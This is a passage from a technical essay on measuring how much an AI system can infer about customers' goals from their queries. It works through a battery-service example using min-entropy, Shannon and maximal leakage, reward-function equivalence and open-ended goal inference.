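Here p(f) is the probability of the most likely contents of f. Suppose an observer's best guess at the whole record has a 0.1 chance of being right, the best guess at the beneficiary 0.6, and the best guess at the domain 0.9. If correct guesses are worth 1, 0.5 and 0.2 respectively, multiplying each value by its probability gives 0.10, 0.30 and 0.18. The observer should guess only the beneficiary, unless some other combination of fields does better. The Bayes vulnerability here is 0.10. Alvim and colleagues prove that Bayes vulnerability is the special case in which the whole record is worth 1 and every smaller part is worth 0.

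They justify introducing worth with the example of a house address. One system stores it as text, with a five-digit house number, a street name of 20 letters and a five-digit zip code. Another stores it as coordinates, two signed numbers of ten digits each. The text takes 129 bits. Its ten digits need 33.2 bits, rounded up to 34, and its 20 letters need just over 94, rounded up to 95. The coordinates take 69 bits, 67 for the digits and 2 for the signs. A system that leaks the text therefore seems to leak nearly twice as much as one that leaks the coordinates, although both reveal the same house. A worth assignment lets the analyst give both forms the same worth.

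Better priors could also remove the discrepancy. Most strings of 20 letters are not street names, and most coordinates are not houses. If there are 100 million equally likely houses, the secret has 26.6 bits of uncertainty in either notation. A longer entry does not mean a more uncertain secret, as with passwords padded with zeroes. Alvim and colleagues acknowledge that an observer can rule out many values in advance, but say that allowing for every quirk of a notation is complicated and error-prone. It would be even harder for human goals, since nobody has a register of real goals to compare with the form.

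The worth assigned to a field must also reflect what it reveals about other fields. Alvim and colleagues cite an estimate that zip code, date of birth and gender together identify a person with 60% probability, and suggest making that combination worth at least 60% of the person's identity. In their medical example, a patient's cancer is sensitive in itself, while smoking matters only to the extent that it predicts cancer. Similarly, a battery's working temperature of 37 is harmless in itself for an AI system to learn, but it suggests an implant, and the implant suggests somebody's illness. Fields can also be harmless separately but revealing together, like an encrypted message and its key, or perhaps "launch in March" and a carmaker's name.

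Whoever wants to protect the secret chooses these worths rather than measuring them, and a different protector would choose others. The definition of a good guess can also completely change the calculated leakage. One of the paper's measures describes an observer who guesses a field only when certain of it. In the battery example, no query makes this observer certain of the product, so the leakage under this measure is zero.

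### Reward functions that produce the same behaviour

Machine learning researchers often represent a goal as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to every possible step (the situation before, the action and the situation after). Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a person's reward function from their behavior. A reward function is much more flexible than a list because it can express how much one outcome matters compared with another. But the numbers are continuous, so there are infinitely many reward functions. If the prior is spread smoothly over them, the chance of guessing exactly the right one is zero both before and after the query, so calculating min-entropy leakage requires dividing zero by zero.

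To get a usable set, the analyst has to group reward functions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which reward functions an observer cannot tell apart, however much behaviour they see. It describes behaviour by a *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, and groups all the reward functions that lead to the same policy.

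One change that leaves behaviour as it was is *potential shaping*. Choose any number Φ(s) for each situation s, with zero for situations in which everything is over, and let γ be the factor by which a person discounts a reward that comes one step later. The new reward for moving from s to s′ is

new reward = old reward + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, suppose one engineer cares only about the finished drone, while another also enjoys having a prototype. If γ is 0.9 and Φ is 5 for the prototype and zero elsewhere, the second engineer gains 4.5 on reaching the prototype and loses 5 on leaving it. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and cancels the gain. The engineers feel differently about the work, but they make the same choices and send the same queries.

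Another such change moves reward between the possible results of one action while keeping the average the same. Suppose one battery in ten arrives broken. An ordinary customer values a working battery at 10 and a broken one at 0, for an average of 9. A peculiar customer values a working battery at 0 and a broken one at 90, which also averages 9, so both will place the same orders.

How many reward functions belong in a group depends on how closely people follow their rewards. If they always choose one of the best actions, and are equally likely to choose any of them, their behaviour shows only which actions are best. For a single choice among three batteries, there are only seven possibilities, because either one battery is best, two tie for best, or all three tie. The formulas apply directly to this finite set. If people are only noisily rational, choosing better options more often but sometimes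 choosing worse ones, the frequencies of their choices also show how much better one option is than another. Skalse and colleagues prove that only the two changes above then leave behaviour the same, so there are still infinitely many groups.

The grouping should also fit what the observer could do with the answer. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares two standards for treating reward functions as equivalent. The first requires them to have the same best policies, and the second, which is stricter, requires them to rank all policies the same way. For example, two customers who both prefer the lightest battery have the same best choice, but if it sells out, one may want the cheapest and the other the longest-lasting. An observer who only has to fill the first order can treat these customers as the same, but one who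 has to suggest a substitute needs to tell them apart.

An analyst could also count a guess as correct if it falls within a chosen distance of the true reward function. The number of bits would then depend on that distance. Subtracting one function's rewards from the other's does not work as a measure, because doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot but leaves the order of policies the same, while a reward function with tiny values and its negative are numerically close but give opposite orders. Skalse and Abate therefore remove the differences that don't affect the order of policies before measuring distance. Their distance is zero exactly when two reward functions put all policies in the same order, and a small distance guarantees that acting on the wrong one loses little reward.

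The groups also hold only for one environment. If better packaging stops batteries from arriving broken, the ordinary customer still gets 10 from an order, but the peculiar customer gets nothing and stops buying. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a reward function that fits all the behaviour in one environment can be wrong in almost any way about actions whose consequences differ in another. A low leakage figure from the battery service is therefore no guarantee that an observer would learn little from the same customers in a different market. The groups also assume unlimited data from people who follow a known rule for turning rewards into actions, whereas a real log is finite and the rule is uncertain. Skalse and Abate work out how far people can depart from the assumed rule before the inferred rewards go wrong.

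### Sentences

Writing goals as sentences requires no form or list of possible outcomes, and customers already express goals this way. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, built an assistant for shopping and household tasks that stores possible goals as sentences such as "I want noodles". It judges how well each goal fits what the user has said by prompting a language model to play a person with that goal and measuring how probable the user's words are in that role.

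The difficulty is deciding when two sentences state the same goal. In one test, Ma and colleagues had a language model write four versions of each answer to five-answer multiple-choice questions, which gave 20 candidates per question. They counted a guess as correct if it was any version of the right answer. If all 20 candidates are equally likely, an observer who needs the exact wording starts with 4.32 bits of uncertainty, and one who needs only the meaning starts with 2.32. The other 2 bits are about wording, like the extra bits in the written address.

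In that test, the researchers knew which sentences belonged together because they had ordered them that way. Customers' sentences are messier, and many overlap without being equivalent. Ma and colleagues tested their assistant on simulated shoppers who wanted a chocolate cake, some with extra conditions such as a gluten allergy. A person who wants a gluten-free chocolate cake also wants a chocolate cake. If both sentences are on the list and their probabilities have to add up to 1, the system treats them as mutually exclusive, although both are true. A random variable has one value at a time, so somebody has to rewrite the sentences until only one can be true of each customer, which leaves them not very different from labels.

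### Goals missing from the list

The calculations so far assume that the customer's real goal is in the set. Suppose the analyst forgets medical implants and gives grid storage, the car and the drone a prior of one third each. With equal priors, the observer's chance of guessing the goal grows by a factor equal to the sum of the largest entries in each column of the channel. With all four goals, this factor is 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.4, which is a min-entropy leakage of 1.26 bits. Without the implant, the largest entry in the last column is 0.1, so the factor falls to 1.7 and the min-entropy leakage to 0.77 bits. The Shannon leakage falls from 0.59 to 0.30 bits.

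The result for the query about long life at 37 °C changes most. Each of the three remaining goals produces this query 10% of the time, so the posterior for each goal is one third, the same as the prior. The query therefore appears to reveal nothing about a customer in the shortened analysis, even though it reveals more than any other query.

An AI system may well account for implants even if the analyst did not. It would guess the product correctly 60% of the time, while the analyst expects about 57%. If the system had the analyst's list, its real success rate would be only 42.5%, because it would be wrong about every implant. With equal priors, leaving out a goal can never raise the min-entropy leakage, since removing a row cannot increase the largest entry in any column. The omission can therefore make leakage look lower than it is, but never higher, which is dangerous for anybody who relies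 on low leakage.

Leaving out the car would be harder to notice. The car never has the largest entry in a column, so the factor would stay at 2.4 and the leakage at 1.26 bits. But the analyst would expect the observer to be right 80% of the time instead of 60%.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied this problem with a robot arm. In their opening example, a person pushes the arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot's hypotheses about what people care about don't include distance from the table. A robot that follows Bayes' rule will still pick whichever hypothesis fits the push least badly, because the rule only compares the hypotheses with each other. Bobu and colleagues argue that the robot should also check whether any of them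 is right.

Bobu and colleagues' method uses a number, β, for how closely a person's actions follow the supposed goal. At zero the person acts at random, and at infinity they act perfectly. Designers usually fix β in advance, but here the robot estimates it together with the goal. If the person's actions look nearly random under every goal on the list, the goal is probably not on the list, and the robot should learn little from the push.

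A battery analyst can make a similar check. An analyst whose list has three goals but omits the implant will expect 10% of queries to be about long life at 37 °C. If a quarter of the projects are implants, the actual share will be 27.5%. Changing the priors cannot explain the gap, because all three goals give the same 10%. A single query would not raise suspicion, but in a log of 1,000 the analyst would find 275 such queries instead of the expected 100.

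This check fails when the car is the missing goal. A mixture of about 35.7% grid storage, 39.3% drones and 25% implants produces the same share of each query as the four real goals do, because the car builders' queries look like those of extra grid-storage customers and drone builders. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness. A robot can sometimes explain a person's input quite well with the wrong goal and attribute the rest to slight noise, and this happens more often as its set of hypotheses gets richer. They think only a lot more input can solve the problem. For the battery service, linking the queries from each project would help, because two queries from a car project are one "cheapest" and one "lightest" 40% of the time, compared with 16% for grid storage or a drone.

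The analyst could add a category called "other", but would have to invent its prior and its row in the channel, because the category is meant to cover goals that nobody has thought of. The table shows four versions of the list without the implant.

| Version of the list | Leakage (bits) | Best guess before a 37 °C query | Best guess after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No "other" | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
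| "Other" has prior 0.10 and sends each query equally often | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| "Other" has prior 0.25 and sends each query equally often | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| "Other" has prior 0.25 and happens to behave like the implant | 1.26 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

An analyst who gives "other" a modest prior gets almost the same figure as one who leaves it out. Only an analyst who happens to guess both the size of the category and its behaviour correctly gets the full 1.26 bits. Some of those bits come from correctly guessing "other", which tells the observer that the customer wants something unlisted but not what it is. If that guess scores zero, the leakage returns to 0.77 bits in every version. The category can therefore show that something is missing, but not how much an observer could learn about it.

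Ma and colleagues use the category only to detect when the list of goals is incomplete, which seems the better use for it. Their assistant always tracks one extra hypothesis, the "Unspecified Goal", for which the language model plays a person without any stated goal. If this hypothesis fits the user's words best, the assistant prompts the language model to propose new goals. In the multiple-choice test, including the hypothesis lowered accuracy slightly, from 94.4% to 93.2% with one language model and from 88.3% to 86.4% with a larger one. But the right answer was always among the candidates, so the test shows how often the extra hypothesis causes errors but not how often it detects a missing goal.

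### Proposing goals as the evidence arrives

People often guess a stranger's purpose without a list of possible ones. To explain how, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) propose in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* that a person who has seen part of a plan thinks of a few ways to complete it, then drops the ones that would make the earlier steps foolish. They turned this idea into an algorithm and tested it on Block Words, a game in which a player watches somebody stack lettered blocks and tries to guess the word.

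After each move, the algorithm does the following.

1. It proposes N new goals. It looks at the letters stacked so far and completes them into words, much as a phone does. If I, N and K are in a stack, it may propose "pink".
2. For each new goal, it works out how somebody with that goal would probably have played from the beginning.
3. It gives the goal a weight, which is the joint probability of the goal and of everything seen so far, divided by the probability of proposing that goal.
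4. It updates the goals that it already had, multiplying each weight by the probability of the latest move under that goal.
5. It draws N goals from the whole collection, with heavier ones more likely to survive, and combines any duplicates.

The division in step 3 keeps the algorithm from favoring a word just because it proposes that word often. Suppose it proposes "pink" four times as often as "wink", but "pink" is only twice as probable. Each copy of "pink" then gets half the weight of a copy of "wink". Since there are four times as many copies of "pink", its total weight is twice that of "wink", which matches their probabilities.

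If the player next puts a T on top of the P, the weight of "pink" drops in step 4, because somebody who wanted to spell it would have no reason to cover the P. The word then probably disappears in step 5.

In the experiment, 100 participants in the United States each saw 8 of 16 scenarios, so 50 people judged each one. Earlier versions of the task gave observers a fixed list of 5 to 20 words. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues told participants only that the goal was an English word of three to eight letters. The available blocks could spell between 145 and 807 words, depending on the scenario. If the words are equally likely, that is 7.2 to 9.7 bits of uncertainty, compared with 2.3 to 4.3 bits for the fixed lists. Participants could add and remove guesses as the scenario went on. Some scenarios included moves that ruled out an obvious completion, and others began with moves that suggested the wrong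 word.

Participants earned ten cents divided by the number of guesses on their list if the right word was among them. This payment rule is a gain function. The expected payment is ten cents times the average probability of the listed words, and that average can't exceed the probability of the most likely word. A participant who cared only about the money should therefore have listed only the most likely word, for an expected payment of ten cents times the Bayes vulnerability.

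The researchers compared the participants' guesses with each method's, using a score that is 1 if the guesses match exactly. The algorithm scored between 0.33 and 0.36. A method that weighed every possible word scored 0.31, and one that completed words without checking them against the player's moves scored between 0.30 and 0.32. Two groups of participants scored 0.44 when compared with each other. The algorithm's lead is small, but it matched people best when it tracked only two words (N = 2), while the method that weighed every possible word tracked hundreds.

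These two words are a poor basis for a leakage figure. When an algorithm tracks at most two goals, the leading one always has a probability of at least one half, and the uncertainty never exceeds 1 bit. Yet the two-word version gave the true word an average probability of only about 0.15. An analyst who used the observer's short list to measure its knowledge would greatly overestimate how much it knows.

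In Block Words, the full set of goals existed before the first move, because the researchers took their prior from a dictionary and from how often people use each word. Only the handful of words that the algorithm tracked depended on the moves. An analyst could therefore calculate the leakage over the full set of 145 to 807 words instead of that handful.

Real projects have no dictionary, and later systems use language models both to propose candidate goals and to score them. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a kitchen robot that combines what a person says with what they do. For example, someone may ask for a healthy breakfast and then fetch oats and fruit. A language model proposes dishes that fit both the request and the actions, scores them, and adds or drops dishes after each action.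 If the robot is still unsure, it may ask, for example, whether the dish should be warm or chilled.

In 967 simulated sessions, the robot named the right dish 57.5% of the time without asking questions, compared with 49.8% for a system based on actions alone and 56.7% for the dialogue method of Ma and colleagues. It had a bigger advantage in the help it gave, which averaged 4.9 unnecessary steps per session, compared with 11.8 for the actions-only system and 13.4 for the dialogue method. When the robot could ask questions, it named the right dish at least 75% of the time after about two per session.

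Ghose and colleagues also gave the robot the complete list of 30 recipes from which the simulated people chose. The right recipe was among the robot's top three guesses 88.9% of the time with the list and 98.1% without it, although the list should make guessing easier. The score may be lower with the list because an exact entry is harder to count as correct than a dish described in free words. If so, the two percentages measure success at guessing different secrets.

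The robot chooses a question by estimating how much each one would reduce the entropy of its beliefs, which is nearly the Shannon leakage of the answer. It asks only if its current entropy exceeds the penalty for interrupting multiplied by the logarithm of the number of listed dishes. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 and four dishes have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is 1.36 bits and the threshold is 0.5 × log₂ 4 = 1, so the robot asks. If the language model adds four more dishes with almost no probability, the entropy barely changes but the threshold rises to 1.5, so the robot doesn't ask. This flaw is minor for a robot, but an analyst who expressed leakage as a share of the largest possible entropy would have the same problem, since the figure would change whenever somebody added an unlikely goal.

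These systems find useful goals, but they do not define the prior needed to calculate leakage. The assistant of Ma and colleagues starts with only "Unspecified Goal" on its list, so its entropy is zero. Suppose that after one remark it has five goals with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is now 2.05 bits and the leakage is −2.05, as if the assistant had known the goal and the remark had made it less certain. The analyst also cannot simply compare the true goal's probability before and after the remark, because the goal was not on the list before. If its probability then was zero, the gain is infinite; otherwise, someone has to specify the value.

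The language model's scores are not a channel either. Ma and colleagues divide each score by the total across all the listed goals, so the scores for one remark add up to 1 across the goals, whereas a channel's entries for one goal add up to 1 across the remarks. The division does not change which goal scores highest, because every goal has the same divisor. But all the scores change whenever the list of goals does, and they do not give the probabilities of remarks the person might have made but did not. Both measures of leakage need those probabilities to compute their averages.

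The analyst can avoid most of these problems by keeping a list separate from the observer's. For example, the battery service could ask a sample of customers what their projects are for, and turn the answers into a fixed set of goals with known frequencies before the AI system sees any queries. The system could then propose goals in any wording, and a judge who had not seen the queries would match its best guess to an entry on the list. This would give a clear meaning to the system's success rate and to its comparison with someone who guesses from the frequencies alone. The simulated kitchen already works much like this, because the people's 30 recipes exist whether or not the robot knows about them. But real customers will have projects that match no entry, and a judge who is generous with matches will raise the measured leakage even if the system has learned no more. The service would therefore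 need to publish the matching rule and the share of unmatched projects alongside the leakage in bits.

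## How splitting and merging goals changes the number

Suppose the battery service surveys its customers and turns their answers into a list of goals. One customer writes "a drone" and another writes "a drone for spraying vineyards". The service can list these as one goal or two, and the answers don't determine which. The *grain* of a list is how finely it divides goals. Changing the grain doesn't change what anyone wants or asks for, but it can greatly change the reported leakage.

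### Shannon leakage adds up across levels

Let X be a customer's goal on a fine list and G the coarser group that contains it, so that anybody who knows X also knows G. To find out X, an observer can first find out the group and then the goal within it. The Shannon entropy of X is the sum of the uncertainty at these two steps:

H(X) = H(G) + H(X | G)

The same is true once the observer has seen the query Y:

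H(X | Y) = H(G | Y) + H(X | G, Y)

Leakage is the drop in uncertainty, so subtracting the second line from the first gives

I(X; Y) = I(G; Y) + I(X; Y | G)

The last term is how much the query reveals about the goal to someone who already knows the group. It is an average of ordinary Shannon leakages, one for each group, so it can't be negative. Splitting goals therefore never lowers Shannon leakage, and merging them never raises it.

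In the battery example, grid storage and cars need large batteries, while drones and implants need small ones. To find the leakage about size, the analyst first combines the channel rows for the uses in each size into one row, averaging them with weights for how common each use is. This gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for large batteries, and 0.05, 0.5 and 0.45 for small ones. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) describes the general operation, which multiplies the channel by a table linking the coarse secret to the fine one. The coarse rows are less stable than the fine ones. If every car builder left the service, the row for large batteries would change, even though the remaining customers would ask for the same things as before.

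With these rows, the query leaks 0.303 bits about the battery's size. It leaks another 0.283 bits, on average, about the product to somebody who already knows the size. The two amounts add up to 0.586 bits, which rounds to the 0.59 bits from the original four-goal calculation.

The chain rule also gives the effect of splitting an entry. Suppose half the drone builders survey crops and half deliver parcels, and both kinds send the same queries equally often. Splitting "drone" in two then leaves the Shannon leakage at 0.59 bits. Now suppose half the car builders make taxis and half make racing cars. Of the taxi builders, 80% ask for the cheapest battery and 10% for each of the others, while 90% of racing-car builders ask for the lightest and 10% for the longest-lived. These average to the original row for cars. If "car" is split, a car builder's query leaks 0.67 bits about which kind of car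 it is. Since a quarter of customers build cars, the total rises by 0.17 bits to 0.75.

### Min-entropy leakage can go either way

Min-entropy leakage has no such rule. In another invented service, half the customers build grid storage and the other half are split evenly among a hundred niche products, with 0.5% of all customers building each one. A query reveals only whether the customer is building grid storage. An analyst could list these goals at three levels of detail.

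| List | Best guess before | Best guess after | Min-entropy leakage (bits) | Shannon leakage (bits) | Total uncertainty (bits) | Shannon leakage as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 entries: grid storage, anything else | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 101 entries: grid storage and each niche product | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.014 | 1 | 4.32 | 23% |
| 200 entries: grid storage also split into a hundred equal kinds | 0.005 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 7.64 | 13% |

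With two entries, the query always reveals the answer. With 101, an observer who would have guessed "grid storage" anyway gains nothing when that guess is right. When it is wrong, the observer has to pick one of a hundred niche products, so the chance of success barely rises. With 200, every entry is equally likely, and the query cuts the candidates from 200 to 100, which doubles the chance of a correct guess.

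Anyone who wants to publish a low min-entropy figure could therefore leave the most common goal whole and split the rest. Splitting every goal in the battery example into equal halves leaves the leakage at 1.26 bits, provided both halves of a goal lead to the same requests. Splitting only the drone goal lowers it to 1.07 bits, because each half is now less likely than "car" after a request for the lightest battery, so the observer guesses "car" instead.

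The percentages in the last column are no more reliable. The observer learns exactly the same thing in every row, but a leak of "13% of the secret" sounds much less serious than a leak of "100%". The other 87% is detail that the analyst added to the secret and that never affected the queries.

A coarse secret can have a higher min-entropy leakage than the fine one it is made from. A group influences the query in two steps. It sets how likely each fine goal is, and the fine goal sets how likely each query is. Espinoza and Smith (2012) proved in *Min-entropy leakage of channels in cascade* that the min-entropy leakage of such a chain can't exceed that of its first step but can exceed that of its second. In the table, the step from the 101 goals to the query leaks only 0.014 bits, while the whole chain from the two groups to the query leaks 1 bit. The chain's Shannon leakage can't exceed that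 of either step.

The first and last rows both give 1 bit, but an observer whose chance of success goes from 1 in 2 to certainty is in a very different position from one whose chance goes from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, discuss a system with 1,000 users, each with a random ten-bit password, that reveals the password of one user picked at random. The leak is 10 bits whether the observer has to name all the passwords or just one. If the observer has to name them all, the chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still negligible. If naming any one user's password is enough, the chance rises from about one in a thousand to certainty.

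They therefore also study the difference between the chances before and after the query, which in the table is 0.5 for the list with two entries and 0.005 for both longer lists. They suggest, roughly, that a leak matters only if the ratio and the difference are both large. An analyst who reports the two chances lets readers see both the ratio and the difference. The difference can't replace bits, because it also depends on how finely the goals are split.

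### Two ways to merge the same four goals

In the original battery example, one analyst might care only about medical privacy and merge all the goals except the implant. Another might care only about the battery's size. The customers, priors and queries are the same for both.

| Secret | Best guess before | Best guess after | Min-entropy leakage (bits) | Shannon leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
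| Implant, or anything else | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Large battery, or small | 0.5 | 0.775 | 0.63 | 0.30 |

By min-entropy leakage, the query reveals nearly three times as much about size as about implants. By Shannon leakage, it reveals more about implants.

An observer who always guesses "not an implant" is right three times out of four without seeing a query. Queries that always revealed the answer would raise this to certainty, a gain of only 0.42 bits. Shannon leakage also counts changes in the odds that don't change the best guess. For example, a request for the cheapest battery rules out an implant, since nobody who wants an implant battery sends it, but the observer would have guessed "not an implant" anyway. For size, the most common query reveals little. A request for the lightest battery leaves the odds between small and large at 5 to 3, which is almost as uncertain as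 a coin toss.

So nobody can follow an instruction to "use whichever secret leaks less" until someone picks a measure. A hospital that orders implant batteries would probably want the implant row whatever the measure, because it doesn't mind if the observer knows that a battery is small.

### Goals that vary continuously

Some goals are quantities, such as how long a drone should fly, and these have no natural smallest unit. Suppose customers want flight times between 10 and 74 minutes, all equally likely. The time in a customer's query differs from the wanted time by up to 4 minutes in either direction, with all errors equally likely. The analyst divides the 64-minute range into equal intervals and treats the interval containing the wanted time as the secret.

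| Width of interval | Number of intervals | Total uncertainty (bits) | Shannon leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 minutes | 2 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 16 minutes | 4 | 2 | 1.73 |
| 8 minutes | 8 | 3 | 2.37 |
| 4 minutes | 16 | 4 | 2.73 |
| 1 minute | 64 | 6 | 3.00 |
| 1 second | 3,840 | 11.91 | 3.09 |

Each time the analyst halves the intervals, the total uncertainty goes up by 1 bit. The halving can continue indefinitely, so this uncertainty grows without limit. The leakage also rises, but by less each time, and it never passes 3.09 bits.

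This is because, by the chain rule, cutting a one-minute interval in half increases the leakage only by what the query reveals about which half the customer wants. People who want 30¼ minutes and people who want 30¾ state nearly the same range of times, so the query reveals almost nothing about the half. For intervals of up to 8 minutes, the leakage is 3.09 bits minus 0.09 bits for every minute of width, so one-minute intervals give a result within a tenth of a bit of the final value.

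The size of the errors sets the limit on leakage. Stated times span 72 minutes overall but only 8 minutes for any one wanted time, a ratio of 9. The base-2 logarithm of 9 is 3.17, and the leakage is slightly lower because customers state the extreme times less often. If customers stated the exact times they wanted, the leakage would equal the total uncertainty and so would also grow without limit.

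Min-entropy leakage also converges here, to log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. Both chances of a correct guess shrink towards zero as the intervals get narrower, but their ratio approaches 9. This limit depends on the intervals being equally likely. If the analyst cut one end of the range much finer than the other, the ratio would be different, as it was with the niche products.

### Maximal leakage

*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) bears on whether one measure could cover goals at every level of detail at once. It starts from a practical difficulty with eavesdroppers. A program for logging in to remote computers sends each keystroke as the user types it, so someone on the network can see the timing. The gaps between keystrokes depend on which keys are pressed, so they carry information about the password. But the program's designer doesn't know exactly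 how passwords affect timing, or whether the eavesdropper wants the password at all.

Their answer is to consider every secret U that influences the observation Y only through some variable X, such as the timing before the designer disguises it. *Maximal leakage* is the largest min-entropy leakage over all these secrets:

maximal leakage from X to Y = the largest, over every such U, of log₂ [ V(U | Y) / V(U) ]

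U may have any finite number of values and may depend on X at random, so it could be X itself, a group of values of X, or some much finer secret behind it. There are infinitely many candidates. Issa and colleagues nevertheless prove that the answer is a simple formula:

maximal leakage = log₂ [ the sum, over every y, of the largest C(x, y) ]

The largest entry is taken over all values x with a prior above zero. In the battery example the sum is still 2.4, so the maximal leakage is 1.26 bits, whatever the four priors are.

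Maximal leakage gives a guarantee about secrets that nobody has listed. Suppose customers work in 50 equally common regions, and a customer's region influences the query only through the product. The observer's chance of guessing the region is 0.02 before seeing the query and at most 2.4 × 0.02 = 0.048 after. Issa and colleagues show that the formula stays the same if the observer makes several guesses, needs only to come close, or decides what to guess after seeing the query. Maximal leakage is never lower than Shannon leakage.

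The proof has two halves. The easier half shows that no secret can beat the formula. The probability that the secret is u and the query is y is a sum over the products x:

the sum, over every x, of p(x) · p(u | x) · C(x, y)

Replacing each C(x, y) in the sum with the largest entry in its column cannot decrease the sum, which becomes that largest entry times p(u). This is at most the largest entry times V(U). Adding this bound up over the queries and dividing by V(U) leaves the sum of the largest entries.

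The other half constructs a secret that reaches this value, using a method Issa and colleagues call "shattering". Suppose the priors are 0.5 for grid storage, 0.25 for the car, and 0.125 each for the drone and the implant. The min-entropy leakage about the product is then only 0.32 bits, because "grid storage" is already a good guess. Shattering works as follows.

1. Take the smallest prior, 0.125, as the size of a piece.
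2. Cut each goal into pieces of that size. Grid storage becomes four pieces, the car two, and the drone and implant one each. (If a goal doesn't divide evenly, its last piece is smaller.)
3. Assign customers to the pieces of their goal at random, as if each grid-storage customer had drawn one of four coloured cards.
4. Make the piece the secret.

All eight pieces are equally likely, so the best guess before the query is right with probability 0.125. After seeing a query, the observer guesses any piece of the goal that sends that query most often, and is right with probability 0.125 × (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8) = 0.3. This is 2.4 times the earlier probability, which matches the formula. The observer learns nothing about the colour of a card. The cards matter because they remove the advantage that "grid storage" had as a guess before the query.

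In the example with 200 entries, splitting grid storage into a hundred kinds was a case of shattering. Maximal leakage is 1 bit for all three of those lists, so choosing among them cannot hide the leak. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, proves the same formula by cutting the whole prior into 2ⁿ equal slices, ignoring the boundaries between goals. Once the slices are thin enough, each goal contains at least one whole slice, which the observer can guess.

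### The price of covering every secret

Splitting a goal doesn't change maximal leakage if the split makes no difference to the queries, because the new rows copy the old one and no column gets a larger entry. Other splits can change it. Listing taxis and racing cars separately makes the largest entries in the columns 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, which raises maximal leakage from 1.26 to 1.32 bits. Merging them again averages their rows and hides the 0.9. The guarantee never covered the difference between taxis and racing cars, because whether a car is a taxi affects the query directly and not only through the label "car".

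The list of goals still matters, as it did when the implant was missing. Suppose one customer in a million is a competitor testing the system, who always asks for the longest life at 37 °C. The last column then has an entry of 1, so the maximal leakage rises to 1.38 bits. The competitor's rarity makes no difference, because the formula includes every goal whose prior is above zero, however small. If each of the three queries had a customer who always sent it, the maximal leakage would reach 1.58 bits, the limit for three queries.

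An analyst can't easily settle this from a log. Issa and colleagues prove that an analyst can feasibly estimate maximal leakage from data only with a known lower limit for the smallest nonzero prior, and that the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to one over that prior. The service's 2,400 projects would probably contain no competitor.

An analyst could avoid listing goals by taking the query itself as X. Every goal affects what the AI system sees by affecting the query, so the guarantee would cover any goal. But the system sees the whole query, and the formula returns the logarithm of the number of possible values when X is fully visible. That is 1.58 bits for the three battery queries. If customers could type any 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, it would be about 266 bits. This would allow an observer to go from near-total ignorance to certainty about anything a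 battery company could care about. The figure is correct, but it reflects only how long queries can be.

The worst-case secret may also be one that nobody wants to know. Alvim and colleagues consider a cancer test that is positive for 90% of people with cancer and 7% of people without it. If one person in 125 has cancer, "no cancer" is the best guess even after a positive result, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. The maximal leakage is log₂ (0.90 + 0.93), or 0.87 bits. They show that the leakage reaches this figure if a correct guess of "cancer" earns 1 and a correct guess of "no cancer" earns 1/124. Here, though, the higher figure seems more sensible, since the test reveals something important.

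In general, the rewards that reach the maximal leakage are inversely proportional to each goal's prior. These rewards have the same effect as shattering. Cutting grid storage into four equal pieces and requiring the right piece is equivalent to giving a quarter of the reward for a correct guess of "grid storage". Bordenabe and Smith, in *Correlated secrets in quantitative information flow*, prove a general equivalence between the leakage about arbitrary related secrets and the leakage under arbitrary rewards. An analyst who chooses how finely to divide the goals therefore also chooses, perhaps without noticing, how much each correct guess is worth.

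Maximal leakage still averages over the queries. Issa and colleagues accept this for designers who can tolerate a very revealing event if it is rare enough. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) calls it a key limitation, because rare but revealing outputs can make the average seriously understate the risk. The alternative is *pointwise maximal leakage*, which applies to a single observation:

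pointwise maximal leakage of y = log₂ [ the largest, over every x, of p(x | y) / p(x) ]

If implants are one project in a thousand and the other three goals share the rest, a request for long life at 37 °C has a pointwise maximal leakage of 2.99 bits. The average version stays at 1.26 bits. But the request raises the probability of an implant only from 0.1% to 0.8%, so here too the probabilities should be reported alongside the bits.

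The pointwise version depends on the prior again, so it also depends somewhat on how finely the goals are divided. *Information Leakage Envelopes* (Saeidian, Pinzón and Palamidessi, 2026) gives its upper limit as the logarithm of one over the smallest prior. That is 2 bits for four equally likely goals and about 10 bits if the least likely goal is an implant with a prior of one in a thousand. Splitting every goal into two equally likely ones adds 1 bit to the limit, but the leakage itself rises only if the two lead to different queries.

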